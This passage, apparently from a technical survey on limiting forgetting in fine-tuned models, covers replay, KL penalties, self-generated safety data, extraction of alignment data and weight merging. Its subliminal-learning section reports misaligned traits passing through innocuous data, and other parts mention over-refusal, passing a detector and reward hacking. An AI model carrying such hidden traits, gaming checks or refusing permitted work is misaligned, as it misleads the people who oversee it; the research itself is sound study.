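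Estimating the penalty from samples is noisy. Even if the new model is still identical to the original, each training step pushes it towards whichever output was sampled, and these pushes cancel only over many samples. A less noisy method compares the two models' full next-token probabilities at every position of the sampled text, so the push is zero wherever the models agree. This requires running the original model alongside the new one, or storing the original's probabilities.

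### From web text to mathematics

For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Since they had the pretraining data, they could compare replaying it with replaying text generated by the model.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the web text. With LoRA, which saves resources by training only a small set of added weights, it learned less and forgot more. It forgot least with the KL penalty on full probabilities, which worked about as well on the model's own text as on the real corpus. Next-token training on replay text was only slightly worse.

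Every training document began with a marker for its source, and each sample started from that marker, which indicated to the model what kind of text to write. This made sampling easier than it would be for an outsider, because a downloaded model seldom comes with such a specific cue.

### Sampling from a chat model

Chat models may also be poor at inventing the prompts that replay needs, because their post-training usually teaches them to write answers, not users' questions. Marek and colleagues avoided prompts by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, as in pretraining, and letting it continue. Its outputs included the opening of a medical trial report, an article on the history of Cinderella and a piece of Python code. Post-training had evidently left its ability to imitate the pretraining corpus largely intact.

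They then fine-tuned this model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. Llama 3's training data is not public, so they compared two substitutes: the model's own samples, and public pretraining data from OLMo 3, an openly documented model.

With the KL penalty, both substitutes almost eliminated forgetting. With next-token training, the public text caused more forgetting than using no replay at all, because learning to predict OLMo's data means learning another new distribution. The KL penalty only penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the text, so the text need not match the original corpus closely.

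*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that ordinary next-token training on public stand-in text improved performance on the new task. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on Basque raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%, and mixing public chat data into training on web navigation raised accuracy there by up to 4.5%. These results don't contradict the point above, because they measure performance on the new task, not what the model forgot. Stand-in text can make the new training more efficient and still pull the model away from its old predictions.

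Loss on public text can also be a misleading measure of how much a model has forgotten. *Replay on Demand*, which substituted Nemotron data for Qwen3.5's corpus, reports that loss on the replay text then tracked task performance less closely. A team using stand-in text should therefore test the abilities it cares about directly.

### When the model is full

Replay cannot help if the model has no room for the new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

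Researchers trained models of the same size on mostly English text, some on 20 tokens per parameter and some on as many as 17,000. They then fine-tuned the models on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The briefly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained one lost some English with every improvement in Spanish, and with a strong penalty such models never reached the target for Spanish. At the same pretraining loss, larger models forgot less.

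The small models that companies release for everyday use are the cheapest for outsiders to adapt, but some have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. For such a model, starting from a larger version may work better than strengthening the penalty. It is uncertain how closely the result carries over, because most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test used one with a billion.

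### Which prompts to replay

Multiple-choice tests can miss much of what a chat model forgets during fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers, taken either from energy and engineering documents or from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required a written answer.

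The models had mostly learned to answer briefly. Their median response on IFEval, a test of following instructions, shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote only one sentence and used a capital letter.

InstructReplay aims the replay at this kind of damage:

1. The original model answers 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation.
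2. Each training step uses equal numbers of new examples and saved answers.
3. On the saved answers, a KL penalty keeps the new model's probabilities close to the original's.

Shi and colleagues changed one part at a time to see which mattered. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects.

| Where the replay or penalty applied | New facts learned | Average loss on five general tests | Loss on IFEval |
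|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.2 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| The new answers themselves, KL penalty | 14.0 | 20.6 | 43.3 |
| Text sampled from a start token, KL penalty | 15.6 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| General instructions with a public dataset's answers, next-token training | 15.7 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, next-token training | 15.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

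In Shi and colleagues' tests, using text the model generated from only a start token removed about two thirds of the damage, while Marek and colleagues removed nearly all of it. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of test, since Marek and colleagues measured knowledge and Shi and colleagues mostly measured written answers. Text that looks like a web page does little to protect behaviour that appears only in conversation.

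With the same instructions and loss, training on the model's own answers caused less than half as much forgetting as training on the public dataset's answers. Whether the loss was next-token prediction or a KL penalty mattered much less, so a team short of memory could skip the KL penalty and the second model it requires. Next-token training on the public answers still helped a great deal here, whereas OLMo's text had done harm in the Verilog test. One likely reason is that the public answers were at least written as conversation.

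The instructions in InstructReplay came from a public collection, so the model did not generate all of the data itself. They also covered the same kinds of task as the tests. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the protection extends to abilities missing from the replay data, such as safety behaviour.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) address that question for ordinary abilities. They had frozen copies of Qwen3 models generate questions and answers from short descriptions of known tasks, then mixed these with new training data on medical questions or on judging the position a Chinese text takes. They then tested the trained models on four tasks that were not used in the generated data.

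When the 4-billion-parameter model learned the Chinese task, its accuracy on those four held-out tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 with replay of a single task. With self-made replay of four tasks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, about the same as with replay of real examples. At all three model sizes, replaying two pairs of tasks together also protected accuracy more than replaying either pair alone. Replay therefore protects more than the replayed tasks, but the held-out tasks were fairly similar to them. For example, the replay included school mathematics, and one of the held-out tasks was arithmetic word problems.

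Cho and colleagues also show why average accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting. In one run, 3.56% of the model's answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its average accuracy over the four tasks rose by only 0.05 points.

When the number of training examples is fixed, replayed examples take the place of new ones. When replay filled 59 of 256 places, the largest drop on a held-out task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. Adding replay on top of the new data avoids this but takes more computation.

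### Replaying safety training

Refusals need replay of their own. Minder and colleagues could use the original safety examples, which outsiders seldom have. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model reconstruct such examples:

1. **Queries.** For each of 38 subjects, from violence to copyright, a prompt asks the model to repeat a request that it refused. The prompt also supplies the first words of the reply, so the model continues by writing the request. It does this 512 times per subject.
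2. **Filtering.** A small language model scores how predictable each query is, and the method drops the most and least predictable 5%. It also drops near-duplicates and queries that stray from their subject.
3. **Answers.** The model answers the remaining queries as if a user had sent them.
4. **Revision.** WildGuard, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, checks the answers. Where it finds one unsafe, usually in less than 10% of cases, the original model gets the query again with an instruction to refuse, and the refusal replaces the bad answer.
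5. **Mixing.** Safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Half of them are revised answers, if there are enough.

Producing the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor, and a team can reuse them for every later fine-tuning run.

How well such data replace the original depends on two things. The probability of an example is the probability of its query times the probability of the answer given the query. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence between the two datasets splits exactly in two:

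KL(original data ‖ stand-in data) = KL(original queries ‖ generated queries) + average KL(original answers ‖ model's answers)

The first term, the query shift, is large if the model rarely generates some kind of request that the developer had included. The second term, the response mismatch, is averaged over the original queries and is large if the model never fully learned the developer's answers.

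Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small. Their evidence comes from OLMo 2, whose real alignment data are public. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the generated queries scored 0.455 against the real ones and the answers 0.646, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for queries and 0.244 for answers. The generated data are clearly closer, but a score of 0.455 does little to show that the query shift is negligible. The split also applies only to the data before revision, because a revised answer is no longer a sample from the model.

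They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers to four sets of test queries. The table shows averages over the five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Self-made data | Original data |
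|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% | Not public |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% | Not public |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% | Not public |

Self-made data reduced harm for every model, usually lowering accuracy on the new task by less than a point. BeaverTails made three of the four models far worse, even though the team had removed the answers labelled unsafe. The name "safety dataset" evidently guarantees very little, so anyone who uses one should test it on a small scale first.

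In the direct comparison, OLMo 2 gave harmful answers slightly less often with the self-made set (0.50%) than with the original data (0.60%). This is a weak test, though, because the rate was only 0.95% with no safety data, which left little harm for either dataset to prevent.

For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from replacing unsafe answers with refusals. Mixing in the model's unrevised answers lowered the rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Filtering the queries made no real difference, and discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%. Replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%, well below the 3.73% that the model had started with. So for Llama 3 the method worked as new safety training, on examples that the model had found difficult and that an outside detector had picked out, and did little to preserve the old alignment.

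The training may make the models refuse harmless requests. One of Llama 3's generated queries asked for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. The method treats helping the novelist as a failure to correct, though many people would disagree. Fang and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests afterwards. They also used WildGuard again to judge the final results, so the training may partly have taught the models to pass that particular detector.

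Adding more safety data sometimes increased harmful answers. When its share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07% on one difficult set of queries. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the added data. Alternatively, the supply of revised answers may have run out, leaving a larger proportion of unrevised ones.

### Models that reproduce their alignment data

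The examples a model generates can closely resemble its original training examples because some are reproductions of them. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open chat models readily reproduce examples from their alignment data, sometimes word for word but more often with small changes, such as different numbers in a mathematics problem. Counting only near-exact copies would have missed at least nine tenths of the reproduced examples. The models even reproduced data from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and does not train a model to imitate the questions.

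The team then used about 930,000 generated examples to train the base version of OLMo 2 7B. On six of eight tests, the resulting model scored higher than, or within a point of, a model trained on the real alignment data. It fell short in advanced mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and especially in following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%), probably because too few of the generated examples covered that skill. Models reproduce some kinds of example much more often than others, so a stand-in set can have large gaps even when most of its examples are excellent.

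This helps a team that has lost its own alignment data, but it also means that a developer who releases a model may expose data it paid for. *Extracting alignment data in open models* calls such data a "secret recipe" and a competitive advantage in its ICML 2026 summary. Barbero and colleagues add that distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs, may amount to training indirectly on the other developer's dataset.

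It is unclear who owns an example that a model has reproduced with slight changes. If the developer's data included real conversations, a team that generates stand-in data may also end up storing personal details. Screening the output for names and other identifying information before saving it would reduce that risk. Generating examples also helps in unlearning, where the model can write its own forget set.

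### Do self-made data carry the model's faults?

The main objection to training a model on data it generated is that the data will contain the model's own faults. Visible faults are manageable, as the revised answers for Llama 3 show, but hidden ones are harder to deal with because a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and removed everything except numbers and punctuation. A second copy of the model, trained on those sequences, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

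Worse traits also transferred. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which makes it misbehave broadly, and then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with no sign of misbehaviour. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls. When the training data was number sequences instead, the figure was about 10%.

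The effect appeared only when both models came from the same starting model or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, it cannot move against the teacher's step and will almost always move partly in the same direction.

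Self-made replay satisfies the condition exactly, since the original and its copy start with the same weights. The copy therefore already has all the original's traits, and replay can't pass on new ones. But replay could keep a fault in place that the rest of the training is meant to remove, even if the replayed text looks harmless. The theorem supports this only loosely, and the replay experiments above did not test it. The more direct danger is in training a clean base model on text from a faulty chat version of it.

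In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how general the effect is. In open models, they found that it was strongest with a medium-sized LoRA component and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also required the same context in training and testing. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only about 13% of the time with no system prompt. Before this training, the model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

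This is reassuring for teams that train all the weights, as Shi and colleagues did, but it does not settle the matter. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, not misalignment, and the theorem does not involve LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

Revising the text may not remove a hidden trait either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student on faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirmed that paraphrases can transmit a preference in Llama 3.1 8B, and traced the effect to a single direction in the model's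 activations. If worse traits are also transmitted through a single direction, activation steering might detect or cancel them.

The revision step in GR-SAP has the same limitation. The original model writes the refusals, so revision replaces the harmful content but may not remove a hidden trait. Testing the model for bad behaviour before generating any text is therefore more useful than inspecting the text afterwards. Using an unrelated model to write the revisions would probably block hidden transfer, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that outside answers cause more forgetting. A reasonable compromise is to use the unrelated model only for the few answers that need correcting.

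## Changing the weights with only the original model as a guide

Replay protects old behaviour by training the model on examples of it. A team can also protect it without examples, by comparing the new model with the original at every training step or by limiting how far the weights move.

### The frozen copy

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually keeps a second copy of the original model, whose weights stay frozen. One round works like this:

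1. The model in training, q, answers a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model scores each answer x, and the trainer subtracts β · log( q(x)/p(x) ), where p is the frozen copy.
3. An update makes the answers with above-average results more likely and the others less likely.

The subtracted amount, averaged over q's answers, is β times the KL divergence, so the ideal result is the tilted distribution. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as under the original model loses 0.3 points of reward.

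Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on recorded pairs and doesn't sample new answers. The frozen copy appears inside its loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( q(x_w)/p(x_w) ) − log( q(x_l)/p(x_l) ) ] )

Here x_w is the preferred answer, x_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit reward in place of a trained one. The loss flattens once the gap in brackets is large compared with 1/β, so with a larger β, training stops widening the gap sooner.

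The loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls, but the lost probability goes to answers that nobody judged.

A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of a picture, so diffusion DPO compares how well the new model and the original predict the noise added to the picture. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) derives a version with an extra term that lets the new model move further from the original on preferred pictures than on rejected ones.

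Both methods measure drift only on the training prompts. If those prompts are all about cooking, the loss doesn't measure changes in the model's medical answers or its refusals, even though the same weights produce them. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty computed only on the new answers barely reduced the damage to instruction following. Those models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, but the penalty has the same limitation in both cases. Extending the penalty to other prompts would protect more of the model's behavior and would make it a form of replay.

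### Training on the model's own current outputs

On-policy training uses outputs the model has just produced, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning imitates a fixed set of examples. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about on-policy methods.

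A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, in various wordings, and gives the wording in an outside dataset only 1% of the time. A model that drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative odds of the right ones has a KL divergence from the original of −log 0.4, or 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. A model that always gives the dataset's wording has a divergence of −log 0.01, or 4.6. On-policy training starts from the wordings the model already uses, so it can stay much closer to 0.92.

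The reward may not be essential. *TMS* (2026) attributes much of the advantage to supervision that changes along with the model, and approximates the effect without a reward. If that is right, a team without a reward model could still get some of the benefit.

The method depends on the model already producing correct answers often enough for sampling to find them. If a model gets a question right once in 10,000 attempts and the trainer samples 16 answers, only about one such question in 600 yields a correct answer to reinforce. The same problem affects on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores the learner's own answers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* notes that on-policy distillation takes a lot of compute and struggles when the base model gives the relevant text a low probability. Teaching a model new facts or a new language therefore usually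 requires outside examples, and the trainer has to find a way to use them without changing the model too much.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lowering it reduces forgetting but also slows learning from the new data. FINCH, the method proposed in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, lowers it only when the model predicts the new data badly.

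The reasoning has two parts. A training step can change any old prediction by at most a constant times the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The size of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the current loss, L. For small steps, the increase in the loss on old tasks is therefore at most roughly

C · η · √L

where η is the learning rate and C depends on the network. The limit covers every old input, so applying it requires no old data. FINCH keeps it constant by setting

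η = η_base / √L

The method sets the learning rate from a running average of the loss and caps it at 0.00005. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold. The usual schedule instead lowers the rate after a short warm-up.

In one experiment, two models were trained on facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about those authors and the average change in their scores, in percentage points, on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

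| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old abilities | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Ignoring hard tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
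| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the original | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Ignoring tokens that are hard for the model to predict preserves its old abilities mainly by preventing it from learning, because the hard tokens here are the new names and facts. FINCH learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. Summed over two models and three subjects (the invented authors, chemistry, and instructions in Galician), the losses in old abilities were 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

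Because that figure is an average, gains on one test can cancel losses on another. Llama's average of −1.2, for example, includes a fall of 4.2 points on a common-sense test. FINCH also made Qwen's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right, though it did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. For the other methods, the team reported the checkpoint that did best on the new task. This favours learning over retention, so a more cautious setting might have narrowed the gap. The theory assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Still, FINCH is an easy method to try first because changing the learning rate adds almost no computation.

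### Low-rank updates

LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the correction off restores the original model exactly, so one set of weights can serve as both the model in training and the frozen copy.

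Researchers disagree about whether LoRA reduces forgetting. Biderman and colleagues argue in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that it does. Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more in the mathematics experiment from the previous section. In the table above, LoRA learned almost as much as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot somewhat less on average, but Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell more with LoRA (16.4 points) than with ordinary fine-tuning (13.9 points).

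The disagreement is less surprising given that LoRA's rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. Even a single direction can matter a great deal. Minder and colleagues, for example, made their models easy to jailbreak by removing one direction from the activations. LoRA is useful for saving memory and undoing a change, but it shouldn't be the only protection against forgetting.

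### Averaging and adding weights

If two models have the same architecture, a team can combine their weights directly. Averaging an original model θ₀ with its fine-tuned version θ₁ gives

θ = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁

with a between 0 and 1. A more general form adds the changes from several fine-tuned versions to the original:

θ = θ₀ + w₁ · (θ₁ − θ₀) + w₂ · (θ₂ − θ₀)

If w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, this is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models. Neither operation needs data or training, and the result runs as fast as a single model.

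Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 0.5 leave the input unchanged, and so do 0.5 and 2, but their average, 1.25 and 1.25, multiplies it by about 1.56. Models fine-tuned from the same original usually have weights close enough for averaging to work better than this, but that isn't guaranteed.

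The evidence for merging models to reduce forgetting is mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work that averaged models from before and after alignment to trade alignment against retention. Its own attempt to reduce forgetting by merging two models failed, which surprised the team. In the FINCH comparison, averaging with the original model did worse than no protection. This is odd, since an averaged model would normally score between the two models it combines. Perhaps choosing settings for the new task favoured a heavily trained model and an average close to it.

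For image models, averaging weights improved results, but combining predictions improved them more. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one trained to match the prompt and the other to produce attractive images, counting each version equally. The original model scored 0.22 for matching the prompt and −0.15 for attractiveness. Averaging the weights raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.04, and combining the two models' predictions at each denoising step raised them to 0.61 and 0.26. Combining predictions took 10.1 seconds per image instead of 5.1 because both models have to run. The two versions also used different noise settings, which may have put averaging at a disadvantage.

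### Aligning image generators from samples alone

Image generators that need only one to four steps pose a special problem. They turn noise into a picture without giving its probability, so a trainer cannot easily compute a KL penalty against a frozen copy. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, propose FAV, which needs only samples from the two models and a reward:

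1. Generate one batch of pictures with the current model and another with the original.
2. Work out a small move for each current picture. It combines a pull towards similar pictures from the original, a push towards higher reward, and a push away from the other current pictures.
3. Train the generator to produce the moved picture from the same noise, and repeat.

The pull keeps the model near the original, and the push between pictures preserves variety. The moves take place in the feature space of a separate image encoder, because pixel distances poorly reflect what a picture shows.

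On a four-step generator, FAV raised the average aesthetic score from 4.80 to 6.61, while diversity fell from 0.83 to 0.75. DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient with no such pull, reached a similar score, but diversity fell to 0.55. The model trained with FAV took 0.1 seconds per picture, while best-of-256 took 28.6 seconds and reached only 5.68. The test used the same 32 kinds of object as training, so it does not measure how well the improvement carries over to new subjects. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the original distribution from limited samples is inaccurate for high-dimensional data such as images.

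Reward-weighted transport distillation, from Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, needs no reward gradient. It also aims at a different target, a mixture of two tilted distributions:

target = (1 − ρ) · tilted current model + ρ · tilted original model

In each round, both models generate pictures, which are weighted by exp(r/β). Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total movement, then pairs current pictures with similar, highly weighted ones. The generator learns to move each picture part of the way towards its match.

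In the three-answer example with β = 1, setting ρ to 1 gives A, B and C their ordinary tilted probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With ρ = 0.15, the probabilities settle at 0.07, 0.09 and 0.84 after repeated rounds. Repeatedly tilting the current model strengthens the effect, but the original model's share keeps each answer at no less than 15% of its ordinary tilted probability. With ρ = 0 there is no such minimum, and the model ends up giving only C.

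The method raised the GenEval score of SANA Sprint, a one-step model with 1.6 billion parameters, from 0.73 to 0.80. The model improved most at placing objects correctly and barely improved at counting. With ρ = 1, the score levelled off near 0.77. FAV, which had to estimate gradients because this reward is not differentiable, stayed at 0.73.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a human-preference score and looked for side effects:

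| Training method | Preference score (the target) | Match to prompt (CLIP) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.31 | 0.2753 | 0.73 |
| Reward-weighted transport | 32.45 | 0.2761 | 0.75 |
| FAV | 35.74 | 0.2718 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT | 37.02 | 0.2573 | 0.62 |

Only reward-weighted transport improved all three, but it also raised the target score least. In the table, methods that optimized the reward more strongly did more damage elsewhere, which may be due as much to the strength of the optimization as to the methods themselves. Stopping each method at the same target score would make the comparison fairer.

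### Distilling guided samples into the weights

Test-time steering can produce the training examples for a weight change. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* introduces DAV, which alternates between two steps:

1. **Search.** Generate pictures with the current model, using guidance and resampling to find varied ones with high rewards.
2. **Distil.** Train the model to make the denoising paths that led to those pictures more likely, then search again with the improved model.

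As with replay, the distillation step penalises the model for missing any kind of picture in its examples, which helps preserve variety. A variant called DAV-KL also penalises the model for moving away from the original model.

The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts with an aesthetic reward. ImageReward, a separate model of human preference, helps detect reward hacking. DAS is the test-time method from the section on steering diffusion models.

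| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS, no training | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV plus search at test time | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score without losing diversity, so training is worthwhile here mainly for speed or for a higher score than steering alone can reach. Repeating the search also mattered, since the aesthetic score did not rise when the team distilled only samples found with the original model.

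Each search tilts the current model rather than the original, so the tilts compound over repeated rounds. If every step were exact, two rounds with β = 1 would equal one round with β = 0.5, and the model would keep drifting from the original for as long as training continued. The same compounding occurs in reward-weighted transport with ρ = 0, and it is why DAV-KL needs its extra penalty.

### A network that adjusts the weights for each prompt

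A fixed change to the weights has to suit every prompt. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) keeps the image model frozen and trains a second network to produce LoRA corrections for it based on the prompt, the unfinished picture and the step number. The second network can produce a new correction at every step, at a few key steps or only once at the start.

With a new correction at every step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 5 seconds per picture instead of 3, and its human-preference score rose from 0.250 to 0.296. DyMO, a gradient-guidance method, scored 0.294 but took 162 seconds. On FLUX, a newer and larger model, the time rose from 15 seconds to 20.

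HyperAlign needs more than the original model as a guide, and its training loss also keeps the network close to pictures that people preferred in public datasets. Without those pictures, the preference score rose further, to 0.313, but the match between picture and prompt fell from the original model's 0.275 to 0.250, a sign of reward hacking.

### Setting the strength after one training run

Choosing β normally means training several models and comparing them. *DeRaDiff*, introduced earlier as a way to blend an original model with its aligned version, avoids most of that work. Suppose the aligned model has reached the tilted distribution for some β. Raising the original's probabilities to the power 1 − λ and the aligned model's to the power λ, then multiplying, gives

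p(x)^(1−λ) · [ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ]^λ = p(x) · exp( λ · r(x)/β )

After rescaling, this is the tilted distribution for a penalty of β/λ. A λ of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the aligned one, and values in between give weaker alignment. *DeRaDiff* applies the formula at each denoising step. If both models add the same amount of noise, the new mean is simply

(1 − λ) · original mean + λ · aligned mean

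Blending step by step differs from blending the distributions of finished pictures. Zhang and colleagues object that the derivation drops terms whose effect is hard to measure. They instead define the training objective at each step and show that the same sampler is then exact, assuming training has reached the optimum of that objective. Their approach therefore changes the justification more than the procedure.

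DeRaDiff tests the blend by aligning the image model SDXL at six strengths, with β from 500 to 10,000, and using one aligned model to imitate the others. Average errors were below 0.5% of the score when λ was between 0 and 1, but the scores themselves hardly varied. From β = 2,000 to 10,000, the average PickScore, a measure of human preference, ranged only from 0.2308 to 0.2313. When the model aligned at β = 2,000 imitated the others in that range, its errors reached about 0.0003, more than half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The blend can therefore show roughly which strengths work, but not which of several close candidates is best.

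Blending the weights is more convincing as a repair for reward hacking. The model aligned at β = 500 had begun to show reward hacking. Blending it with the original at λ = 0.25, which corresponds to β = 2,000, recovered the detail and style of a model aligned at that β. Setting λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the aligned model, and the pictures eventually deteriorate.

Each alignment run took about 336 GPU hours, so trying six strengths by blending instead of training for each one saves 1,680 GPU hours. Blending runs two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation for each picture, so a service that generates many pictures might use DeRaDiff to find a good strength and then train once more at that value.

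### When training pays for itself

Steering costs something on every request, while training costs a lot once. Training pays for itself after

requests = cost of training / cost saved per request

Suppose training costs as much as 1.5 million generations. Best-of-16 adds 15 generations to each request, so a trained model that replaces it breaks even after 1,500,000/15 = 100,000 requests. Other plans give different answers:

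| Plan | Generations saved per request | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Train once to replace best-of-16 | 15 | 100,000 |
| Train three times to find the right strength | 15 | 300,000 |
| Train once, then blend with the original on every request | 14 | About 107,000 |
| Train once, then use best-of-4 | 12 | 125,000 |
| Train once to replace best-of-4 | 3 | 500,000 |

The calculation leaves out the scoring of outputs. It assumes that both approaches give equally good results and that the trained model stays in use long enough to break even. A service with 1,000 requests a day would need 100 days to break even in the first row, and would have to start again if it changed its base model or reward.

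When steering requires a lot of compute, training becomes the more efficient choice after far fewer pictures. Training HyperAlign's network for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 8 GPU hours, which Xie and colleagues equate to making 178 pictures with DyMO or 240 with FreeDoM, another guidance method. A team that expects to make only a few dozen pictures would still do better to steer, especially while it is choosing a reward.

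## Removing a concept or a body of knowledge

A model that works well may still contain something that must be removed, such as a patient's record, the text of a novel, an actor's face or a method for making a weapon. Machine unlearning means removing it without retraining the model from scratch.

The ideal result is the model that the developer would have had without the unwanted data. Let D be the original training data and F the part to forget. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, give the classical requirement as

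distance( unlearned model, model retrained on D without F ) ≤ ε

Training involves chance, so the distance is between two distributions of possible models. This distance must be zero for exact unlearning and small for approximate unlearning.

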